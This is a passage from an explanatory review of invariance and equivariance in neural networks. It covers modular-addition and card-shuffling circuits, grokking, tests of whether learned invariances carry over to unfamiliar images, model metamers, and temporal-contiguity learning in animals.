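| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 |
| *Sum* | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

A single wave gives the correct answer the highest score, but the lead can be very small. With modulus 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the two neighbouring candidates score 0.998. Waves of different frequencies all peak at the correct answer but mostly have different values elsewhere, so adding them widens the lead.

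The network can compute these waves even though a and b arrive separately. For each frequency, write w = 2πk/p. The first layer turns a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The next step uses the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Raising a by 1 turns its point by the angle w, and lowering b by 1 turns the other point back by the same angle. Each point is equivariant, and combining them cancels the two turns. This is another equivariant-to-invariant circuit, like those in InceptionV1.

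### Why invariance leads to waves

In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove that certain kinds of network must have weights of this form if they are invariant to a finite group. The simplest case is a single unit invariant to shifts around a ring of d positions. Its weights are complex numbers, each a point in a plane given by a length and an angle.

Shifting the input is equivalent to shifting the weights the other way. Because the unit is invariant, the shifted weights compute the same function as the originals. For many activation functions, two sets of weights of the same overall size can compute the same function only if one is the other multiplied by a complex number u of length 1, which turns every weight by the same angle. A theorem by Shahverdi and colleagues generalizes this argument.

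Moving one step around the ring therefore multiplies the weight by u. After d steps, we are back at the first weight, so u^d must equal 1. The angle of u is then k/d of a full turn, for some whole number k, and the weights form a wave that completes k cycles around the ring.

For the four-pixel ring, one such wave has weights (1, i, −1, −i), where i is a quarter turn. The image (0,1,3,0) gives −3 + i, and shifting it one step to the right gives −1 − 3i. These two numbers have different angles but the same length, √10. In real numbers, the same unit is a pair of filters, (1,0,−1,0) and (0,1,0,−1). Adding their squared responses, as in the energy model of complex cells, gives 9 + 1 = 10 for the first image and 1 + 9 = 10 for the second.

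The theorem also applies to groups in which the order of transformations matters, except that the waves become matrices. If the weights form a complete set of waves, one can tell from them which group the network is invariant to. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of inputs related by an unknown transformation and, for three small groups, recovered the correct table of how the transformations combine. This usually worked even with moderate noise in the data. However, the loss directly rewarded invariance and a complete set of waves, so the experiment tests how well one can read the group from such weights but doesn't test whether ordinary training would produce them.

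The proof requires complex-valued weights, which few networks use. For deep networks, it covers only the first layer and makes further assumptions about the weights. Whether it extends to attention is an open question. It also predicts waves that extend over the whole input, while image classifiers usually learn filters confined to a small region. The proof gives a reason to expect waves in networks that learn modular addition, but it doesn't strictly apply to the networks in the next experiment, which have real-valued weights and attention.

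### How the circuit forms during training

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues traced how this circuit forms in a small transformer. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero.

The network quickly got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs. This delayed improvement is called grokking. In terms of invariance, the network first learned the answer for some members of each orbit and much later gave the same answer for the rest.

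The trained network relied on waves of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its scores. Of the 512 units in its main hidden layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70 per cent, so the other components had been slightly harmful.

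Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier stages of training and calculated two losses. The restricted loss keeps only the five waves and shows how well they work on their own. The excluded loss removes the five waves and measures the error on the training examples, so it shows how well the network would do without them. Together, they reveal three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
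| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, so the network was learning the examples without the waves. |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat. |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly fell. |

The circuit formed gradually in the second phase, well before it visibly affected accuracy on new pairs. Accuracy improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorized answers that were interfering with the circuit.

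Weight decay appears to drive the whole process. With less of it, the network took much longer to grok, and without any regularization (a pressure towards simpler weights), it did not grok at all. Varma and colleagues (2023) explain this as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, in which the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same scores. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their account correctly predicted two further effects. In ungrokking, a network that has grokked loses its ability to generalize when it continues training on too few examples. In semi-grokking, late generalization stops at partial accuracy.

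Calculating Nanda and colleagues' two losses requires knowing the five final frequencies, so researchers can use them to trace how the circuit formed but not to predict when a new network will grok. The task also doesn't fully determine which circuit a network learns. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work by Zhong and colleagues (2023), who found that transformers trained on modular addition can learn either of two algorithms, the "Clock" or the "Pizza". Both start by arranging the numbers in circles.

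A newer theory explains why individual units settle on one frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that square the sum of their inputs. Each unit's random initial weights mix all frequencies. For modular addition and similar tasks, the paper proves that the frequency that dominates a unit at the start almost always remains, while the others decay exponentially fast.

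The theory predicts that the winning frequencies will be spread evenly over all possible frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of 56. One possible reason is weight decay, which favours a compact solution and is not part of the theory. The theory also assumes that the network trains on every possible pair, so its results for single units do not by themselves explain how a network generalizes to pairs it has not seen.

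### Shuffling five cards

The order of the two numbers doesn't matter when adding them. Researchers have also studied tasks where order matters, such as combining two shuffles of five cards. The 120 possible shuffles form a group called S₅. The network receives two of them and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices. One can write each shuffle as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that reorders five numbers the way the shuffle reorders the cards. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Writing the elements of a group as matrices in this way is called a representation, and a representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones.

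To test a candidate answer c, the algorithm combines the two shuffles with the reverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. This sum is called the trace. For the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of cards that end up where they started. If c is correct, its reverse undoes the two shuffles and the trace is 5. Otherwise, at least two cards are out of place and the trace is at most 3. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and their traces are waves like those described above.

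In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two irreducible representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. One, the standard representation, is the 5 × 5 representation with a constant part removed. The other, the sign representation, gives 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Using only these two parts of the scores reduced the test loss by 70 per cent, while removing what remained had no effect on the loss. Networks trained from different random weights often used different representations.

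*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies the same design and task but reaches a different conclusion. In its account, each unit tracks a card from one place to another. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place i, and the second moves the card in place j to place 1. In the paper's example, a unit receives 2i − 6 from the first shuffle and 6 − 2j from the second. The total is 2(i − j), which is zero exactly when i = j, meaning the card from place 5 ends up in place 1.

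ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so this unit also outputs zero when i is less than j. A second unit with the opposite signs is active in those cases. If either unit is active, the card did not go from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 possible pairs of starting and final places, and the pairs that occurred identify the shuffle.

The unit is also invariant in a sense, since it gives the same response whatever happens to the other four cards. The 24 shuffles that move the card from place 5 to a given place i form a coset. Stander and colleagues found that almost every unit they examined responded in nearly the same way to all members of a coset, though the cosets were not always of this kind. They also tested their account by editing activations, and interpreted the results as support for it.

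### An account that combines the two

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) argues that both descriptions of single units are correct but neither fully explains how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues do not show how ReLU units multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account leaves too much open, because many choices of weights would make the total zero in the right cases, and some of these would also bring it close to zero in wrong ones.

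Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights. For the standard representation, there is at least one unit for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final place, and all of these units use the same five values for the intermediate places. Each unit lowers the score of every answer that moves a card from the unit's starting place to its final place, by an amount set by the unit's activation.

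For example, suppose there are three cards, the first shuffle swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and the second swaps those in places 2 and 3. Each of the nine units has a starting place and a final place, and computes ReLU(i − j). The first shuffle moves a card from the unit's starting place to place i, and the second would move a card from place j to the unit's final place.

| | Final place 1 | Final place 2 | Final place 3 |
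|---|---|---|---|
| Starting place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting place 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting place 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The correct answer moves the card in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 2 to place 1, and the one in place 3 to place 2. All three entries are 0, so this answer gets no votes against it from any unit. Leaving every card in place gets 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 votes against it, and each of the other four wrong answers gets 1 or 2.

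This works for any two shuffles. For the correct answer, i equals j for every card. For a wrong answer, i and j differ for some cards, but the differences i − j sum to zero over all the cards because each intermediate place occurs once as i and once as j. At least one difference must therefore be positive, and the corresponding unit counts against the answer.

Changing either input shuffle only reorders the scores. The network is therefore approximately equivariant in each input, although its architecture doesn't require this.

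Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled researchers. The circuit for the standard representation needs 5² = 25 units, while the other needs at least 10² = 100. Across all the representations of S₅, how often networks learn each one follows the size of the smallest set of vectors it needs, not the size of its matrices.

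The theory of He and colleagues supports part of this account. It implies that each unit's weights for an input come from one representation through a single pair of vectors, as in Wu and colleagues' circuit. It does not imply that those vectors belong to a small set that the group reorders, and it concerns networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

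To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues asked how much of a network's accuracy each could guarantee without trying every input. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
2. Calculate the idealized network's margin, the lead of the correct answer over the next best one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could reduce this lead.
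4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

For example, if the idealized network has a margin of 5 and the differences between the two networks can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be correct. An inaccurate explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because its idealized network differs too much from the real one.

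A good explanation also saves time. Because the circuit is equivariant in both inputs, the idealized network has the same margin for every pair of shuffles, and checking one pair is enough. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and obtained these results:

| Basis for the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues' account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
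| Wu and colleagues' account, 55 networks with no known deviation from it | 91.7% |
| Coset account of Stander and colleagues | 0% |

Using Wu and colleagues' account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of them. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone.

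The average of 50.4 per cent therefore combines networks that the account explains well with networks that it explains poorly. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks that it explained poorly and found that in some, the units did not all use the same values for the intermediate places. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In others, some of the required combinations of starting and final place were missing. The networks still solved the task, but how they did so remains partly unexplained.

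A guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. The calculation has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions for the coset account may have been stricter than necessary. A high guarantee is much more informative, because it is hard to get one quickly without describing most of what the network does.

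Editing activations has the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' tests on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and got results in the same direction as before. Passing such a test may therefore support an explanation only weakly, though failing one can count strongly against it.

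## Do learned invariances hold for inputs unlike those seen in training?

Networks become invariant mainly to what varies in their training data, and a network that does well on familiar images may lose its invariance on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can't check a network on every possible photograph, as they can check a card-shuffling network on every possible input.

Suppose a network correctly labels both sharp and blurred photographs of a hundred kinds of animal. It may have a shared mechanism, such as units that respond to fur or a snout whether or not the picture is blurred, and that contribute to the label for every animal. Or it may have a separate solution for each category, with some detectors for blurred dogs and others for blurred cats. Either could label these animals correctly, so to tell which the network has, one has to test it on blurred pictures of an animal that was always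 sharp in training. The network should still label that animal correctly if it has a shared mechanism, and fail if it has separate solutions.

### Transforming only some categories

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* by dividing the categories of a dataset into two groups. They transformed half of the training images from the first group and none from the second. Then they measured accuracy on transformed images from each group, and repeated the experiment with more and more categories in the first group. The network always had to choose among all the categories, so the results were comparable.

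Their main dataset had more than 50,000 photographs of 388 people, with each person as a category. They trained a version of AlexNet on it with one of 12 transformations at a time:

- two changes of colour (greyscale and altered hues)
- five filters or similar operations (blur, high-pass, horizontal and vertical filters, and inverted contrast)
- two kinds of noise
- three geometric changes (a quarter turn, a half turn, and "thinning", which halves the width of the image).

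They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with blur, high-pass filtering and the two kinds of noise. Some of the other transformations already occur in ImageNet, so they couldn't be kept out of the training data.

When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, the networks were almost perfect on transformed images from those categories and poor on transformed images from the rest. The transformation itself had become a clue to the category. If only one of the 388 people ever appears blurred in training, a network can give that person's name for every blurred picture, whatever the face looks like. The errors fit this explanation, because the networks mostly mistook transformed images of other people for someone who had appeared transformed in training.

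Accuracy on the second group rose as the first group grew, but how much it rose depended on the transformation. For colour, a few transformed categories were enough, probably because ordinary photographs already vary in lighting. For filters, accuracy rose substantially, roughly in proportion to the number of transformed categories for faces and logarithmically for ImageNet, perhaps because faces resemble one another more than ImageNet's objects do. Invariance to thinning carried over less well, and accuracy on quarter and half turns rose by only a few percentage points. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that geometric changes are harder because they rearrange the parts of an object over long distances.

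To find out whether single units had become invariant, they compared a unit's activation for an image, a, with its activation for the transformed copy, b:

invariance = 1 − |b − a| ÷ (b + a)

If the activation falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the invariance is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67. They averaged this over the images that activated the unit, since a unit that is inactive for both versions contributes nothing. They counted a unit as active if its activation was above 10 per cent of its maximum for faces, or 5 per cent for ImageNet. Setting every activation below the threshold to zero turned off 80 to 90 per cent of the units for each image but reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent overall.

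In the layer before the output, the units became more invariant as more categories appeared transformed in training. Their invariance closely followed accuracy on the second group but not on the first, where accuracy could be high with hardly any invariance. Once more than a few categories appeared transformed, the units were almost equally invariant for both groups. This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, because separate solutions would make the units more invariant for the categories that appeared transformed.

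The evidence is still correlational, since Zaidi and colleagues did not change the units' invariance directly and measure the effect on accuracy. The networks could also have learned to rule out people from the second group whenever an image was transformed, because the training data never showed those people in transformed images. This could happen even if the units were invariant. But it applies to blur as well as rotation, so it doesn't easily explain why accuracy was so much lower for rotation.

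### The same label from different evidence

Zaidi and colleagues left open how a network copes with a transformation when its units aren't invariant. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) describe one possibility. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST digits, excluding nines, in four orientations or three horizontal positions. One set of networks had the symmetry built into the first layer, a second relied on augmentation, and a third combined augmentation with a penalty on the invariance error. This error is half the squared distance between the network's scores for an image and its scores for the transformed copy.

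They also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the score for the correct label. If a network uses the same strokes of a digit at every orientation, its maps should match once they are turned upright. The last column of the table shows how similar the maps are, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Transformation | Method | Accuracy (%) | Invariance error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
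| Quarter turns | Built-in symmetry | 94.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Built-in symmetry | 96.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmentation | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Networks trained with augmentation alone were nearly as accurate as those with built-in symmetry, but they relied on different parts of a digit at different orientations. In the last hidden layer, the representations of the four versions of a digit could be far apart and still fall within the region for the right label. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the networks trained with augmentation learned a separate set of features for each orientation.

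This differs from the union over cases in InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, where the left-facing and right-facing detectors are roughly mirror images, so flipping the picture should flip the saliency map and leave the similarity high. However, the similarity of 0.17 may exaggerate the difference, because the maps kept only pixels with at least 90 per cent of the strongest pixel's influence. A slight change in which pixels ranked highest could produce a very different map.

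Moskalev and colleagues then blended the digits with pictures of clothing. Even a small proportion of clothing made the augmented networks' predictions much less consistent across orientations or positions, while the other two methods stayed consistent. Built-in symmetry also preserved more of the original accuracy, and the penalty did so for shifts but not for rotations.

### Why an invariance penalty can reduce sensitivity in general

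The penalty made the networks more invariant but reduced their accuracy by about 6 percentage points for rotations and 3 for shifts. To explain this, Moskalev and colleagues analyse a linear network that multiplies its input x by a matrix W. If ε = x − gx is the difference between an image and its transformed copy, the invariance error is ½‖Wε‖². Gradient descent on this error, with very small steps, follows the equation

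dW/dt = −W εεᵀ

The part of W that responds to ε therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−‖ε‖²t), where t is training time, and the rest of W doesn't change. So the largest singular value of W, which is the most W can magnify any input, never grows.

If the transformation in the two-pixel model is a mirror flip of the image (1,0), then ε = (1,−1). The model's weights, (1.2, 0.8), are the sum of a symmetric part, (1,1), and an asymmetric part, (0.2,−0.2). The penalty removes the asymmetric part, so the weights approach (1,1) and their length falls from about 1.44 to 1.41.

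Moskalev and colleagues conclude that a network becomes invariant to one transformation by becoming less sensitive to all changes in its input, but the proof doesn't establish a claim that broad. In the example, brightening both pixels by 1 raises the output by 2 before and after training, so the model has lost only its sensitivity to the flip.

The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from experiments with nonlinear networks. Moskalev and colleagues tried three versions of the penalty, and each made the networks considerably less sensitive than augmentation alone did. One possible reason is that shrinking the scores lowers the squared error, since halving them all cuts it to a quarter. But one version divided the error by the size of the scores, so this can't be the whole explanation.

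A more recent benchmark, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), reports an extreme case in a network trained to classify objects from sets of points in space. The invariance penalty dropped towards zero almost immediately, while accuracy stayed at chance for the first ten epochs. A network that ignores its input would produce the same pattern. But training on the same views also failed without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the failure.

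### Measuring invariance on unfamiliar images

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge et al.) measures invariance separately from accuracy by calculating how far the responses to an image's transformed copies lie from their average. If a unit's activations for two versions of an image are 2 and 4, their average is 3 and each deviates from it by 1.

They apply this idea in three ways:

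- In the last hidden layer, they divide the deviation by the typical distance between different images. If that distance is 10, the example above gives 0.1.
- At the output, they compare the predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
- In the convolutional layers, they measure equivariance by rotating each channel's map for the original image and comparing it with the same channel's map for the rotated image.

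Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks with augmentation and ten with built-in symmetry for 45-degree rotations. All twenty reached more than 98 per cent accuracy on rotated digits. The researchers then tested them on noisy, blurred and colour-inverted digits, on characters from another dataset, and on greyscale photographs. They included untrained networks for comparison.

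In the last hidden layer, the augmented networks were only slightly less invariant than those with built-in symmetry, and both were far more invariant than the untrained ones, so some of the learned invariance had carried over to unfamiliar images. At the output, however, the untrained networks were the most invariant and the augmented networks the least. This is probably because the untrained networks' outputs barely varied, as with the untrained network in Quiroga and colleagues' comparison. Kvinge and colleagues warn that apparent invariance on very unfamiliar images may likewise reflect insensitivity.

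Moskalev and colleagues measured a rapid loss of invariance at the output, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the hidden-layer result. At the output, both studies found augmentation less reliable than built-in symmetry on unfamiliar images. Hidden features may stay fairly invariant but still change enough to alter the predicted probabilities. The studies also used different architectures, which may explain part of the difference.

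During training on the rotated digits, the ordinary networks became more invariant in the last hidden layer and at the output, but their convolutional layers did not become noticeably more equivariant. The third measure compares each channel only with itself, so it would miss a family of rotated detectors like those in InceptionV1. Kvinge and colleagues therefore searched AlexNets for filters that were rotated copies of one another. Augmentation did not seem to produce such filters, though Kvinge and colleagues describe this search as preliminary.

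### Invariance to things that matter

A network can also be too invariant. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) study changes to an image that would make a person choose a different label but leave the network's output unchanged. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a change that people barely notice changes the network's label.

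To find changes to an image that leave its class scores the same, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards, so no information about the image is lost. It produces as many output numbers as it has input numbers. The first 1,000 are the scores for ImageNet's classes, and the rest aren't used for classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

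Any network with fewer scores than pixels must give some different images the same scores. Surprisingly, these images could look like natural pictures of a different class. The classifier performed about as well on ImageNet as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent compared with 28.7 per cent. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same problem when they used gradient descent to match the scores of an ordinary 152-layer ResNet.

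They blame cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. Once a network has learned one feature that predicts every training label, learning another does little to lower the loss. To demonstrate this, they added a clue to the MNIST training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge revealed the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. The test images had no such pixel in the first version and randomly chosen textures in the second.

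Jacobsen and colleagues also tried a different loss. They trained a second classifier to identify the digit from the outputs the first one didn't use, and trained the network to make this impossible. All the information about the digit should then end up in the scores.

| Clue | Network and loss | Error with the clue (%) | Error without a reliable clue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00 | 73.80 |
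| Pixel | Invertible network, cross-entropy | 0.00 | 57.09 |
| Pixel | Invertible network, new loss | 0.02 | 34.73 |
| Texture | ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00 | 87.83 |
| Texture | Invertible network, cross-entropy | 0.18 | 73.71 |
| Texture | Invertible network, new loss | 0.53 | 59.99 |

The new loss helped a lot, but the networks still made many errors. The experiment also shows a limit of Achille and Soatto's argument that minimal representations discard only nuisances. A digit's shape isn't a nuisance in their sense, because it isn't independent of the label. But if a pixel reveals the label, a representation can ignore the shape and still be sufficient and minimal on the training data.

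*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training a network to resist small adversarial changes can make excessive invariance worse. Such training teaches the network to give the same label to every image within a certain distance of the original. If a change of that size can turn a 3 into an 8, the network is trained to label that 8 as a 3.

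How much invariance is useful depends on the task. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) concerns a test in which people or networks must tell a rotated object from its mirror image. A representation that discards all information about orientation would not suit this test, though it might help in naming the object.

### Images that people can't recognize

Two different inputs are metamers for a network if they produce the same activations in a chosen layer. If that layer is the sum in the four-pixel network, the uniform image (1,1,1,1) is a metamer of (0,1,3,0), because both give a sum of 12.

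In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to compare networks with people. They started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations in one layer as a natural image. All later layers then matched too, so the network gave both images the same label. If people share the network's invariances, they should also recognize the same kind of object in both images.

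In each experiment, about twenty people chose among 16 categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. They could recognize metamers from the early layers of ten image classifiers, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance for the last layers. Many of the metamers from the last layers looked like noise. Two speech networks gave similar results when listeners identified one of 793 words.

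Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, though still harder than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Adding anti-aliasing to an AlexNet made metamers from its middle layers much more recognizable, but those from its last layers only slightly more.

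The benefit of adversarial training is consistent with Jacobsen's finding because the two tests involve different kinds of images. Jacobsen searched for small changes to an image that alter its true label, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and placed no limit on the distance from the original image.

Like people, other networks usually couldn't recognize late-layer metamers from standard networks, and their accuracy closely tracked that of people. Many of the invariances therefore seem to be quirks of a single network rather than requirements of the task. Adversarial training and anti-aliasing both reduced these quirks, so learning to recognize objects doesn't inevitably produce them. People might have quirks of their own, but no one can currently test this in the same way.

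Networks that did better on unfamiliar images did not tend to have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 image classifiers, the correlation between the two was −0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on another, and neither was statistically significant. Recognizable metamers aren't enough to show that a network resembles human vision, since a network that copied its input would also have them. Unrecognizable metamers are more informative, but they mostly show how a network responds to strange images that it would rarely receive in use.

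### Tests on newer models

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the main experiments of Zaidi, Moskalev, Kvinge, Jacobsen and their colleagues on models from 2025 or 2026. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) partly follows up the metamer experiments, but it used older architectures and measured recognition with other networks instead of people. Late-layer metamers of single networks, including a vision transformer, were again unrecognizable.

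Lukas and colleagues then adjusted each image to match several networks in turn. With four convolutional networks, this method produced late-layer metamers that other networks could often recognize, which supports the idea that unrecognizable metamers reflect quirks of individual networks. The method didn't work with four standard transformers. With four adversarially trained transformers, it produced natural-looking images, but other networks still had trouble recognizing them.

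*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, could find the same shape in another picture. When several transformations changed a flat shape at once, every model scored below 80 per cent, while people were almost perfect. The models often described the same shape differently when its orientation or texture changed, so they had no consistent description to match across pictures.

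The activations from the image-processing part of a model may still contain information about the rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested the encoders that turn pictures into activations for vision-language models. A linear classifier received the activations for a handwritten character and its rotated copy, and had to choose the rotation from nine angles. For every encoder, it did much better than the 11.1 per cent expected from guessing, yet the full vision-language models failed to use this information.

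## What do studies modelled on animal and infant development show?

Most of the image networks described so far learned from separate, labelled photographs. Animals learn from a continuous stream of unlabelled images, sometimes of only a few objects, and human infants start with blurred and nearly colourless vision. Researchers have reproduced each of these conditions in networks to test whether it makes recognition more invariant or more robust.

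### How time can replace labels

You are probably looking at the same thing now as you were a fraction of a second ago. Its image on your retina may have shifted, grown or turned since then, so successive images are often different views of one object. A learner can therefore use timing to work out which views belong together, much as it could use labels to identify the synonyms in Cagnetta and colleagues' artificial data.

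Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, turned this idea into a learning rule. In ordinary Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active at the same time. Földiák's rule replaces the receiving unit's momentary activity, y, with a trace, which is a running average of its recent activity:

trace(t) = (1 − δ) × trace(t − 1) + δ × y(t)

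change in w = α × trace(t) × (x − w)

Here w is a weight, x is the input it multiplies, α is the learning rate, and δ sets how quickly the trace decays. While the trace is high, the weights move towards the current input, even if that input does not activate the unit.

Suppose a line sweeps across three positions, each with its own input, and a unit initially responds only to the first. The table uses δ = ½, α = 1 and an initial trace of 0.

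| Time | Input | Activity | Trace | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.125 | (0.656, 0.219, 0.125) |

If the rule used momentary activity instead of the trace, the weights would stay at (1, 0, 0), because the unit is inactive at times 2 and 3. With the trace, a second sweep after a pause brings them to about (0.50, 0.30, 0.21). The unit is becoming a union over cases, which here are positions. A network needs several such units competing with one another, because a single unit would eventually link every pattern it received. Földiák's network became invariant to shifts, and he suggested that complex cells in the visual cortex may develop in a similar way.

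Rolls and Milward (2000) found that their model of the visual system, VisNet2, worked better when the trace left out the current activity. In the example, the second weight at time 2 would then rise to 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Timing may be unnecessary if neighbouring views look alike. Stringer, Perry and colleagues (2006) show in *Learning invariant object recognition in the visual system with continuous transformations* that spatial similarity can also link views of an object. A slightly shifted view shares many active inputs with the previous one, so it activates the same unit, and Hebbian learning then strengthens the connections from the rest of the new view. To tell whether timing or similarity is responsible, an experiment has to present dissimilar stimuli in succession.

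### Swapping objects during eye movements

Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, did this with monkeys. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to particular objects despite changes in position, size and pose. An object appeared above or below the centre of the monkey's gaze, and the monkey moved its eyes to look at it. At one position, the experimenters swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement. They left the object unchanged at the other position as a control.

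Suppose a neuron prefers object P to object N, and the monkey repeatedly sees P at the swap position and then N at the centre of its gaze. If the cortex links successive images, the neuron should begin to treat P at the swap position as another view of N. In the experiments, the neuron's preference for P did weaken at that position, and in some cases it reversed. *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (Li and DiCarlo, 2010) extended the work to changes of size. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* reported that about an hour and a half of exposure was enough to produce the effect, which did not depend on a reward or a task. It also found that the changes in neurons were large enough to account for the changes in recognition behaviour.

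Because these experiments damage an existing invariance, they are good evidence that timing can alter invariance in the visual cortex, but weaker evidence that timing created it. *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance* also notes that most such studies use sequences that conflict with natural viewing. *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity* found a limit to the effect, since this kind of exposure did not disrupt neurons' preference for an orientation across coarse and fine patterns.

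*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* reports that a deep network can reproduce the swap effect with a learning rule that combines Hebbian learning and prediction. The predictive part discourages changes in a unit's activity from one moment to the next, while the Hebbian part keeps the unit from responding the same way to everything.

### Chicks raised with one object

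Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees from the moment it hatches. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) compared networks with chicks from a 2013 experiment by Wood. Each chick spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees on a display wall. In the second week, one wall showed this object and the opposite wall showed an unfamiliar one. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks scored 79 per cent when the object was shown from the familiar range of viewpoints and 69 per cent when it was shown from 11 new ranges. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both cases.

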